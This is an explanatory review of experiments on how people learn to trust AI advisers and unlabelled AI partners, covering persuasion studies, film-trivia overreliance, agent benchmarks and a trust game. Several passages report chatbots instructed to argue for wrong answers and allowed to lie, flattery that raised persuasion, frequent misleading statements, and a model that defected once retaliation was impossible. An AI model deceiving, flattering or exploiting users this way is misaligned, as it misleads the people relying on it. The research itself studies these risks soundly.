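The adviser built a track record over the first four chats, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth chat it argued against every participant's original answer, and the researchers measured reliance as the share who switched.

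| Share who switched in the fifth chat | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chatbot, people unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, chatbot, people unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, chatbot, people confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, chatbot, people confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
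| Experiment 4, chatbot, people confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human adviser, people confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after every chat, and they relied more on advisers with better records. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but didn't show them the right answers. The adviser's record then made no difference, and about nine in ten people switched in every group.

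Those two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in ways that mattered. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It was also a much harder test of the adviser's influence, because in the fifth chat the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right before, and 21% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

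So the people who had learned to trust a good adviser were the ones most often misled when it finally gave a wrong answer. Their trust may still have been reasonable. Four right answers out of four are a good reason to listen to the fifth, and people can't tell from feedback on past advice that the next piece is wrong.

Experiment 3 also tested whether people need a conversation to learn how reliable an adviser is. Some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Far fewer people followed the hints, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to have learned how good the source was much as they would learn whether a barometer works. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive, but there was little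 sign that it helped people learn how reliable the adviser was.

### Whether people held on to a bad adviser for too long

In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed the chatbot after four straight errors. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration was far from perfect, but it is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems. For the fifth chat, the researchers had picked a question that the participant was very unsure about. Average confidence was 21% on a scale that the researchers treat as running from a pure guess to certainty, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. In the illustrative count, an adviser with four errors still has an estimated reliability of 57%, so whether to follow it would be a close call, and a person with slightly firmer expectations should do so. The researchers also calculate that people this unsure would change their answer about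 40% of the time by chance.

When people were confident in their own answer, four errors had a much bigger effect. In Experiment 3, 21% of people switched, but they were too few to distinguish clearly from the roughly 3% expected by chance.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a chatbot starts high and people lose it rather than gain it, as the count predicts. In Experiment 4, when the chatbot disagreed with people in the first chat, before it had a track record, 83% switched to its answer. A perfect record raised that figure only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance.

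Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well. The chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 67% of the people who could see that record and 38% of those who could not, so feedback apparently raised reliance as well as lowering it. One possible reason is that people who are sure of their own answer have more room to become impressed. Another is that the feedback also showed participants that they had been confident but wrong on two of the four answers they had discussed earlier, which may have made them more willing to listen. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of learning that the chatbot was reliable.

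Across all four experiments combined, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People therefore need feedback on their own accuracy, as well as the adviser's, to decide whom to follow.

### Chatbots and people as advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, or another participant. Both kinds of adviser argued for answers the researchers had assigned, and everyone learned the right answer after each chat. Across all chats, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The chatbot was much more influential when its record was perfect rather than mixed, but a perfect record gave human advisers little or no extra influence.

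This doesn't show that people prefer machines. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or a chatbot. Nearly everyone who talked to the chatbot recognised it, but those who talked to a human could only guess, and they followed the advice about equally often whether they guessed human or chatbot. In the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, people likewise moved about as far towards a human's advice as towards an AI's.

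The advisers also differed in more obvious ways. The human ones were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of their chats, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears a correct answer defended with false claims has reason to think the adviser was lucky and to give them little credit for it. A human expert with a good record might have done as well as GPT-5.

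### Telling a mistake from an intention to mislead

After Experiment 1, participants estimated how often the adviser had been wrong, and their estimates tracked its record well. They then rated two explanations for the wrong statements: that the adviser had made errors, and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that was never right, they rated these explanations 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, which suggests that they knew the advice was bad but had little idea why.

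In this case, GPT-4.5 gave wrong answers because it had been instructed to. It could answer the questions correctly if asked normally. The two explanations call for different responses. A chatbot that makes mistakes in physics may still be useful for other things, and the user can watch for the kind of question it gets wrong. But if someone has set up a chatbot to mislead, the user should not trust it on any subject where that person would gain from misleading them.

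Four wrong answers in a row can be strong evidence that an adviser is deliberately misleading, depending on how often an honest adviser would be right. An honest adviser that is right 80% of the time makes four straight errors about once in 600 attempts. Someone who initially saw a 2% chance that the adviser was deliberately misleading should then raise that estimate to about 93%. But if the questions are so hard that an honest adviser is right only half the time, four straight errors happen once in 16 attempts, and the same person should raise the estimate to only about 25%. Participants had just learned how hard the questions were, so their indecision is understandable.

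These experiments have several limitations. Five short chats in one sitting are not much like months of using the same product. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from Experiments 1 to 3, whose participants were undergraduates at one American university. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade people and allowed to lie. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake might argue for it less cleverly, or more convincingly because it would not be arguing against its own answer. Participants earned nothing for being right, and people might judge an adviser more carefully with money at stake.

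### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effects of money. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could ask an AI, and everybody could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

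In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the three later experiments, among people whose pay did not depend on their answers, those without AI got 27.5% right and those with it got 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer in place of a correct one they had or would have reached alone, and not only on questions they would have declined.

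One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI and without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 and people got 28% right, so their confidence almost matched their accuracy on average, if the scale is read as a percent chance of being right. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 and accuracy was 10%, so people overestimated their accuracy by about 66 points. This overtrust concerns their final answers, not the adviser directly.

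The last three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. Under those rules it pays to answer only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. These are the results of the experiment in which a reminder of the payment came with every question:

| Share of questions | Declined | Right | Wrong |
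|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment helped a little. People asked the AI for an average of 4.5 answers out of 6 instead of 5.3, and they got more right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI. At these rates, a paid participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, and one without it would lose about 3 cents.

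Payment made people decline to answer more often, and the increase was similar with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect. In two of the three experiments, payment improved accuracy only when the AI was present, presumably because people with bad advice had something to gain by ignoring it.

The final experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now do with their summaries. Even though they hadn't chosen to consult the AI, unpaid participants declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when there was no AI.

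Participants' decision to follow the AI's advice may have been sensible even though the result was bad, because they did not know that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI. The researchers argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But a person who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time should answer with its help, with or without payment, and would be highly confident in the answers. The experiments show how much harm this expectation can do when people apply it to a subject where it fails. They don't show how people would behave with an AI that is usually right, which is the more common situation. Larger payments might also have had more effect than a few cents.

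### What people go by when no outcome is visible

Film trivia is unusual because anyone can look up the answer. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's help with the cover letter, and a quarrel with a friend may never show who gave the right advice. In the meantime, people have to judge the adviser by the advice itself.

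People can judge an adviser by how well it puts its case. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but they did not test this against other explanations, such as plain trust in AI. Jones and colleagues' third experiment offers some support. Across all conditions, 42% of people accepted the chatbot's wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% when a wrong answer came as a bare hint. Explanations for false claims more than doubled their acceptance, but a conversation contains arguments as well as fluent prose, so fluency alone may not explain the effect.

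People can judge an adviser partly by its arguments. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. At 50% confidence the gap was about 1 point. People who know something about a subject can catch a bad argument, but others are about as easily persuaded of a false answer as a true one. Judging an adviser by its arguments therefore works least well for the people who most need advice.

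Even people who caught the errors learned little from them. In the groups without feedback, people often resisted the unreliable chatbot in the early chats, when it argued against answers they were sure of. But in the fifth chat they relied on it as much as others relied on the chatbot that had always been right. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Their ratings afterwards reflected the chatbots' reliability slightly better than their behaviour had. In Experiment 2, they rated the reliable chatbot as wrong less often than the others, even though they had followed all of them equally.

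Flattery may also help a chatbot persuade people. When the chatbot disagreed with a participant, its odds of persuading them were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them, and 2.5 times as high if the flattery came in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered some people because they already seemed easy to persuade. People who claimed expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade than others, but people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

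### Agreement as a clue

People can also judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues review older research with human advisers, which found that people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung showed in 2021 that people did so by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them.

Whether that works depends on how often you are right yourself. On two-option questions, if you are right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and you make your mistakes independently, then

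chance of agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is 80% accurate on 62% of questions and with one who is 60% accurate on 54%, so the better adviser agrees more often. Someone who is right 50% of the time will agree with both advisers on half the questions. On trick questions that the person gets right only 30% of the time, agreement makes the worse adviser look better, because the person agrees with the better adviser on 38% of questions and with the worse one on 46%.

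The finding that people cannot learn without feedback may depend on the experiment's design. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions so that participants had been wrong on half of those in the first four chats, and they had every adviser agree with the participant exactly half the time. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about an adviser's reliability. Outside the laboratory, people who know a subject moderately well could use agreement as a clue, and might do better.

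A user's agreement with an AI adviser is evidence that the adviser is reliable only if the adviser forms its answer independently. Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, in which the chatbot endorsed 87% of people's plans, shows how easily that condition fails. If a chatbot adapts its advice to what the user seems to want, the user learns nothing about the quality of the advice from agreeing with it.

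People don't always look for agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay home to prepare a work presentation. A questionnaire had measured which values each participant ranked higher, for example caring for others or personal achievement. One adviser recommended the option those values favoured and used the same values to justify it. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option, for instance by arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

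When participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Perhaps people like to hear the other side from someone who shares their concerns. But the researchers inferred participants' decisions from the questionnaire and did not ask what they would do, so some participants may have preferred the supposedly opposite option.

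The preference faded when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say, and no adviser was clearly ahead. People also turned down all the advisers more often, 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. Park and colleagues never showed participants how any advice turned out, and the dilemmas had no right answers. Participants had eight samples of each adviser's reasoning to go on, and that was often not enough for them to let it act.

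### When the adviser changes

AI advisers often change while people are still learning about them, and recent changes have been large. Everything so far assumes that the adviser stays the same during that time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents complete whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and data analysis. This tests reliability at work people pay for, which is not the same as giving good advice. Its 240 projects had taken human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

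By November 2026 the success rate was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That was more than double the 17.9% its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks later.

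Careful record-keeping can mislead a user in these conditions. A client might give 40 projects to the best agent of October 2025 and accept one, then give 10 to Fable 5.2 and accept four. Pooling all 50 projects gives an estimated acceptance rate of 10%, far below what the new model can do. Counting only the latest 10 gives 40%, but with so few projects, luck could easily have changed the number accepted to two or six. A compromise that counts each old project as a tenth of a new one gives 29%. How heavily to discount the past depends on how much has changed, which the client usually can't know.

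A new version may also improve much more on some tasks than on others. Fable 5.2 does nearly twice as well as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, it beats Opus 5.5 by one scoring method and loses by the other. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. A user who has heard about the new model's gains could easily expect too much of it on a particular job.

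The model named on the screen is not always the one that answers. As a safety measure, Anthropic passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to its Opus models, so someone who judges Fable by the answers they get on those subjects may be judging an Opus model instead.

The clues that people use in place of outcomes also change when one model replaces another. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their last experiment, so they switched to GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 8%. Anyone who had learned to treat flattery as a warning sign would have found GPT-5 reassuring. Yet when GPT-5 argued for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

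## How people choose when nobody says which partners are AI

Someone who picks a seller, freelancer or teammate online often has to choose among strangers, some of whom may be unlabeled AI agents. Jiang and colleagues designed their partner selection game to study such choices. In their first experiment, the AI candidates returned far more money than the human ones. Selectors saw every return but chose AI candidates no more often than humans, apparently because they could not tell which kind of candidate was responsible for the higher returns.

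### One round of the game

The game extends the trust game to three players, and each round goes as follows:

1. A selector receives 10 points and meets two candidates, who appear only as A and B.
2. The selector sends both candidates the same question. Selectors mostly asked how many points the candidates would return, why they should choose them, or what they were like as people.
3. Each candidate writes a reply independently. All three players then see both replies.
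4. The selector invests the 10 points in A, invests them in B or keeps them. An invested stake triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate gives back anything from 0 to 30. The other candidate gets nothing.
5. The selector states how many points they expect each candidate to return, and the candidates guess what the selector chose.
6. All three players see everyone's decisions.

Both candidates decide how much to give back before they know whether the selector has chosen them, so the selector also learns what the rejected candidate would have given back.

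### The groups and the AI candidates

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, and everyone kept the same role throughout. No selector faced the same pair of candidates twice. A selector could meet one of them again alongside someone else, but had no name or past record to recognise them by, so candidates could not build personal reputations. Selectors could learn only how candidates in their group tended to behave, and whether those who wrote in a certain way also returned more.

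Fifteen groups were entirely human, with 225 people in all. In another 15 groups, with 150 people in all, five of the ten candidates were AI. These mixed groups were opaque, meaning players did not know which members were AI. In this first experiment, the researchers did not mention that AI candidates might be present. They analysed the first nine rounds each person played. Participants lived in Britain or the United States and earned £4 plus up to £9, depending on their points in three randomly picked rounds.

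The AI candidates ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Each had a name and a persona with its own background and writing style. The researchers explained the rules to the model but gave it no advice on strategy. In each round, they asked it first for a reply to the selector and then for the number of points it would return. It received no information about earlier rounds or the rival candidate's message, so it could not learn from experience or adapt to the humans.

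### Better partners whom nobody preferred

The table shows averages for the three kinds of candidate.

| | Humans in all-human groups | Humans in mixed groups | AI in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points returned | 12.3 | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Points selectors expected | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Belief error | +0.5 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| Message length in characters | 48 | 48 | 120 |
| Share of rounds in which selectors invested in one | 93% | 45% | 41% |

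The AI candidates were better partners in other ways too. Their returns typically differed from their average by about 3 points, compared with more than 6 for humans, so choosing one was less risky. They also returned what they promised, while human candidates tended to return less than they promised, particularly in later rounds.

None of this won the AI candidates more investments. The difference between 45% and 41% could easily be chance, and in the remaining 14% of rounds selectors kept their points. Competing with AI did not noticeably lower a human candidate's chance of being chosen, which was 44% in mixed groups and 46% in all-human groups. Perhaps for that reason, human candidates didn't start writing longer messages or returning more points.

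Generosity was therefore a poor strategy for a candidate in these groups. Selectors chose AI and human candidates about equally often, but a chosen AI kept about 11 of the 30 points, while a chosen human kept almost 19. A company that wanted its agent to make money under these conditions would have reason to make it less generous.

Jiang and colleagues call a selector's choice optimal if neither of the other two options would have paid more. Selectors chose optimally in 68% of rounds in all-human groups and 57% in mixed groups. In the all-human groups, picking one of the three options at random would have been optimal 46% of the time, rather than 33%, because options sometimes tied for best.

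Selectors in mixed groups still earned more than those in all-human groups, but they needed no skill to do so. Someone who always invested and chose between the candidates at random would get back about 12.3 points a round in an all-human group and 15.2 in a mixed one, because half the candidates in mixed groups were generous. Someone who could recognise the AI candidates and picked one whenever possible would average about 17.4. Misplaced trust kept selectors from gaining as much as they could have from the AI candidates, but it didn't leave them worse off than if the AI had never joined.

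### Picking the longer message

Selectors could have done better by always investing in whichever candidate wrote the longer reply, without knowing anything about AI. Jiang and colleagues calculated that this rule would have picked an AI in 95% of the rounds that included at least one, and the candidate with the higher return in about 75% of all rounds. In the second half of the game, when selectors had some experience, they reached only 63% on each measure.

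The first of those 63% figures is close to what random choice would produce. With random pairing, about five rounds in nine have one human and one AI to choose from, two in nine have two humans, and two in nine have two AIs. Someone who always invests and chooses by coin toss would therefore pick an AI in 64% of the rounds that include one.

The rule shows the messages contained useful information, but it is a harsh standard for selectors. The researchers knew which candidates were AI and had expected the AI to be wordy. A newcomer has no obvious reason to think a longer message comes from a more generous person, and in the all-human groups the rule did no better than the selectors.

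Selectors also had little time to discover the rule. Over nine rounds, a selector would see about five pairs of a human and an AI. In the other rounds, both candidates were of the same kind, and their messages gave much weaker clues. A statistical model that used the length of a message and any promise in it predicted AI returns fairly well but explained little of the variation in human returns.

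Asking about points may have helped selectors. In all conditions, the rounds in which they asked about points had the smallest belief errors and the smallest gap between what selectors earned and what they could have earned. But selectors chose their own questions, so those who asked about points may simply have been more careful players.

### Crediting the wrong kind of partner

The selectors might have chosen as they did because they disliked the way AI candidates wrote, or because they misjudged how much each candidate would return.

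Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the first explanation in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a 2025 conference paper on the same experiment. Each extra point that a selector expected from one candidate over the other multiplied the odds of choosing that candidate by about 1.4. After accounting for these expectations, they found no sign that selectors avoided AI candidates. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a bias worth about one and a half points of expected return, but that would still be much smaller than the 5.4 points by which selectors underestimated the AI.

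The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. Selectors expected nearly the same return from both kinds of candidate, although the true averages were almost 8 points apart. They expected far too little of the AI candidates and slightly too much of the humans. Jiang and colleagues call the cause misattribution, meaning that selectors credited one kind of partner with the other's behaviour. Good experiences with AI candidates raised selectors' expectations of humans, and disappointing experiences with humans lowered their expectations of AI.

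Selectors in mixed groups came to overtrust humans during the game. In the first round, they expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. In the last round analyzed, they expected 13.7 and the humans returned 9.7. Selectors therefore expected a profit of almost 4 points from investing in a human, but the average investment made a small loss.

More than half of that change came from the humans becoming stingier, which selectors failed to notice. Human candidates in the all-human groups also gave back less in the second half of the game, but selectors there lowered their expectations to match. This supports the idea that the AI candidates' generosity hid the humans' growing stinginess in the mixed groups. A selector who meets two humans who return less than before, and then an AI that returns 20 points, has little reason to think that candidates in general are getting worse.

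Selectors made the opposite error with promises. At first they believed candidates' promises, then gradually learned that people promise more than they return. In the mixed groups, they made the costly mistake of applying the same discount to the AI candidates, which kept their promises.

### A model of learning from the wrong partner

Jiang and colleagues described this process with a standard model of learning from experience, the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In its simplest form, people move their expectation part of the way towards what they have just seen:

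new belief = old belief + α × (return − old belief)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate α sets how strongly people respond to it. At a rate of 0, they never change their expectations, and at a rate of 1, they expect the last outcome to repeat exactly.

To allow for misattribution, the researchers used two beliefs and four learning rates. B<sub>h</sub> is the return a selector expects from human candidates and B<sub>b</sub> the return expected from AI candidates, or bots. R is the return from the chosen candidate. If that candidate is human, the beliefs change as follows:

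new B<sub>h</sub> = B<sub>h</sub> + α<sub>hh</sub> × (R − B<sub>h</sub>)

new B<sub>b</sub> = B<sub>b</sub> + α<sub>hb</sub> × (R − B<sub>h</sub>)

If the chosen candidate is an AI, they change as follows:

new B<sub>h</sub> = B<sub>h</sub> + α<sub>bh</sub> × (R − B<sub>b</sub>)

new B<sub>b</sub> = B<sub>b</sub> + α<sub>bb</sub> × (R − B<sub>b</sub>)

The rates α<sub>hh</sub> and α<sub>bb</sub> measure correct learning, in which experience with one kind of candidate changes the belief about that kind. The other two, α<sub>hb</sub> and α<sub>bh</sub>, measure misattribution. If both are zero, the selector learns about humans and AI separately. If all four rates are equal and the two beliefs start out the same, the selector in effect has a single belief about all candidates.

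Selectors only stated what they expected from A and from B, and the researchers later sorted those answers by whether each candidate was human or AI. The model therefore applies even if selectors did not think of the candidates in those terms.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a selector expects 12 points from everyone and has a learning rate of 0.3, while AI candidates actually return 19 points and humans return 11. The selector invests once in an AI and once in a human.

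| | Expected from AI | Expected from humans |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 12 |
| After separate learning | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| After pooled learning, AI outcome first | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| After pooled learning, human outcome first | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| True return | 19 | 11 |

With separate learning, the AI outcome raises the belief about AI by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, and the human outcome lowers the belief about humans by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points. After two rounds, the selector has a reason to prefer AI. With pooled learning, the first outcome raises the single belief to 14.1, and the second lowers it by 0.3 × 3.1, to about 13.2. If the human outcome comes first, the belief ends at about 13.9, because later outcomes count more. In either order, the selector has no reason to prefer one kind of candidate.

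More rounds of pooled learning would not correct the error. The single belief about all partners would settle around 15, the average of 19 for AI and 11 for humans, and stay about 4 points too low for AI and 4 points too high for humans.

The real selectors' beliefs look like this kind of slow, pooled learning. As a rough check, a pooled belief that starts at 11.8 points and moves towards 15 at a learning rate of 0.1 reaches about 13.6 after eight outcomes. That is close to the 13.7 points that selectors expected from humans in the last round.

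Jiang and colleagues tested the model more formally by fitting it to all but one of the groups and predicting the beliefs in the remaining group. In the opaque groups, the full model predicted no better than a simpler one with a single belief about all candidates. The full model predicted better than the simpler one in their later experiments when labels showed which candidates were AI.

The model assumes that selectors learned only from the candidate they chose, although they also saw what the other one would have returned. That probably doesn't affect the main conclusion, because a selector who pooled both returns would end up with nearly the same average. The model also ignores the messages, so it can describe selectors' failure to distinguish between the two kinds of candidate but can't explain it.

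Pooling can also be reasonable. Someone who can't tell the candidates apart should expect the average return from each. That person will overtrust the humans and undertrust the AI, but only for lack of information. If selectors made a mistake, it was overlooking clues that could have helped them tell the candidates apart.

### Why complete feedback was not enough

In Jones and colleagues' experiments with a single chatbot adviser, people learned how reliable it was only when they saw the right answers. Selectors in the partner selection game had better feedback, because they saw the exact returns in every round, including those from partners they had turned down. This feedback brought their expectations close to the actual returns in the all-human groups, but not in the mixed groups.

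Selectors in the mixed groups didn't know which returns came from AI candidates and which came from humans. A return of 20 points was evidence about AI candidates and a return of 8 was usually evidence about humans, but selectors saw only that each came from someone called A or B. People can use feedback to correct a belief about a kind of partner only if they can tell which partners are of that kind.

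People can also assign credit or blame wrongly when they know who their partners are. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command five aircraft in a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players saw the final score only after a series of decisions, so they knew which adviser had recommended what but couldn't trace the result to a particular decision. After a bad result, they often blamed one adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small, but the study complements the partner selection game, where people could trace each return to a candidate but didn't know whether that candidate was human or AI.

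Suspecting that some partners are AI does not by itself change whom people choose either. At the end of the first experiment, 83% of participants in the mixed groups thought their group had included at least one bot, and 55% of those in the all-human groups wrongly thought the same. In their second experiment, Jiang and colleagues told everyone in advance that some candidates might be AI, but selectors without labels still chose both kinds about equally often. More time may make a difference, since selectors in a third experiment with 18 rounds came to choose AI candidates more often even without labels.

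### Whether people can spot an AI by its writing

The messages in Jiang and colleagues' experiment differed visibly, but selectors didn't use the differences. Other research suggests that people often look for the wrong signs, which may explain why.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put unlabelled AI agents into three-person teams that worked on tasks by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI. They identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI but mistook 28% of the human ones for AI, so they did no better than chance.

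A computer program did far better with the same conversations. In teams of two humans and one AI, it identified the AI 95% of the time, when a random guess would be right a third of the time. AI teammates used a wider vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Participants relied on different clues, some of them misleading. They tended to think teammates with a conversational style were human, but the AI agents wrote more conversationally. They also suspected teammates who replied quickly of being AI, although speed did not distinguish AI from humans in these teams.

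These participants never learned who their teammates were, so they couldn't find out which clues worked. Selectors in the partner selection game didn't learn who was AI either, but they did see which messages came with high returns, and this was enough for them to make money.

People can recognise an AI when they have longer with it and the signs are stronger. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players described abstract figures to each other for 50 rounds. Of those who played with an unlabelled GPT-5, 83% decided their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who played with a human. GPT-5 was very wordy in this game. Two copies playing together still used 56 words per description at the end, while pairs of humans used six.

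The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to keep its descriptions short and to compare the figures to familiar things, as people do. With these instructions, 59% of its partners believed it was human, which is no different from guessing. By comparison, 84% of people with a human partner believed their partner was human.

This result suggests that the longer-message rule could easily stop working. In the partner selection game, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write no more than one sentence, but its replies were still two and a half times as long as the humans'. More detailed instructions might have removed the difference, and selectors would then have lost the best clue for finding the AI candidates, even if those candidates were just as generous.

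### What depends on the AI being generous

GPT-4o returned 64% of the 30 points it received, while the human candidates in the mixed groups returned 38%. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses as a benchmark a meta-analysis of earlier trust games between people, in which receivers returned an average of 37%. By that standard, the human candidates were typical and GPT-4o was unusually generous.

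Jiang and colleagues argue that their findings don't depend on GPT-4o, because developers train most language models to be agreeable and the models tend to be wordy. After the experiments, they gave five other models the same instructions and the selectors' original questions. All five wrote longer messages than humans, and all but a small model from Mistral returned more points. But nobody played against these five models, so the check doesn't show how people would respond to them.

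Models released since then vary much more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play such a game once. Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% over a similar series of Google's Flash models.

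Some of the cooperative models were also less dependable than their averages suggest. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most of the first nine rounds against the same opponent, then always defected in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Selectors who judged such a model by its early record would trust it too much in the last round.

These models played against each other and against fixed strategies, so they may behave differently with people. Affonso also ran only one trial of each pairing for the most advanced models. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported broadly similar results. In its games, players could pay into a shared fund that benefited everyone, and models built to reason at length before answering contributed less than ordinary language models.

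If AI candidates were stingy, misattribution would have the opposite effect and could do more damage. Suppose AI candidates returned 5 points and humans 11. A selector who couldn't tell them apart would come to expect about 8 points from everybody, less than the 10 points from not investing. It would then be sensible to stop investing, and humans who would have returned a small profit would no longer be chosen because of the AI candidates' behaviour.

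The experiment had only one kind of AI, so a selector who could spot the AI candidates would also have known which candidates were generous. A real marketplace would probably contain both generous and stingy AI agents, run by different companies for different purposes. A selector who spotted an AI there would still need to know which model it used and what its owner had told it to do.

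## What labelling the AI partners changes

When selectors can't tell which partners are AI, they attribute the machines' generosity to humans. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which an icon showed whether each candidate was human or AI. Selectors at first avoided the candidates marked as AI, then came to prefer them. In an earlier experiment, people who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated less, and they did not become more cooperative with experience. The difference between these results depends more on what the label let people learn than on how long they played.

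### Ten rounds with labels

The first of the two labelling experiments used 30 mixed groups, with the same roles and GPT-4o candidates as before. Half the groups saw the icons. The researchers told everyone that some candidates might be AI, so the groups differed only in whether people knew which ones.

AI candidates returned about 19 points on average with or without labels. Humans returned 11.0 points in the unlabelled groups and 12.2 in the labelled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Without labels, selectors again chose both kinds about equally often. Jiang and colleagues found that selectors' choices reversed during the game when candidates were labelled.

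| Selectors in labelled groups | First two rounds | Second half of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI candidate | 36% | 54% |
| Chose a human candidate | 53% | 39% |
| Kept their points | 11% | 7% |
| Points expected from AI | 13.7 | 18.2 (last round) |
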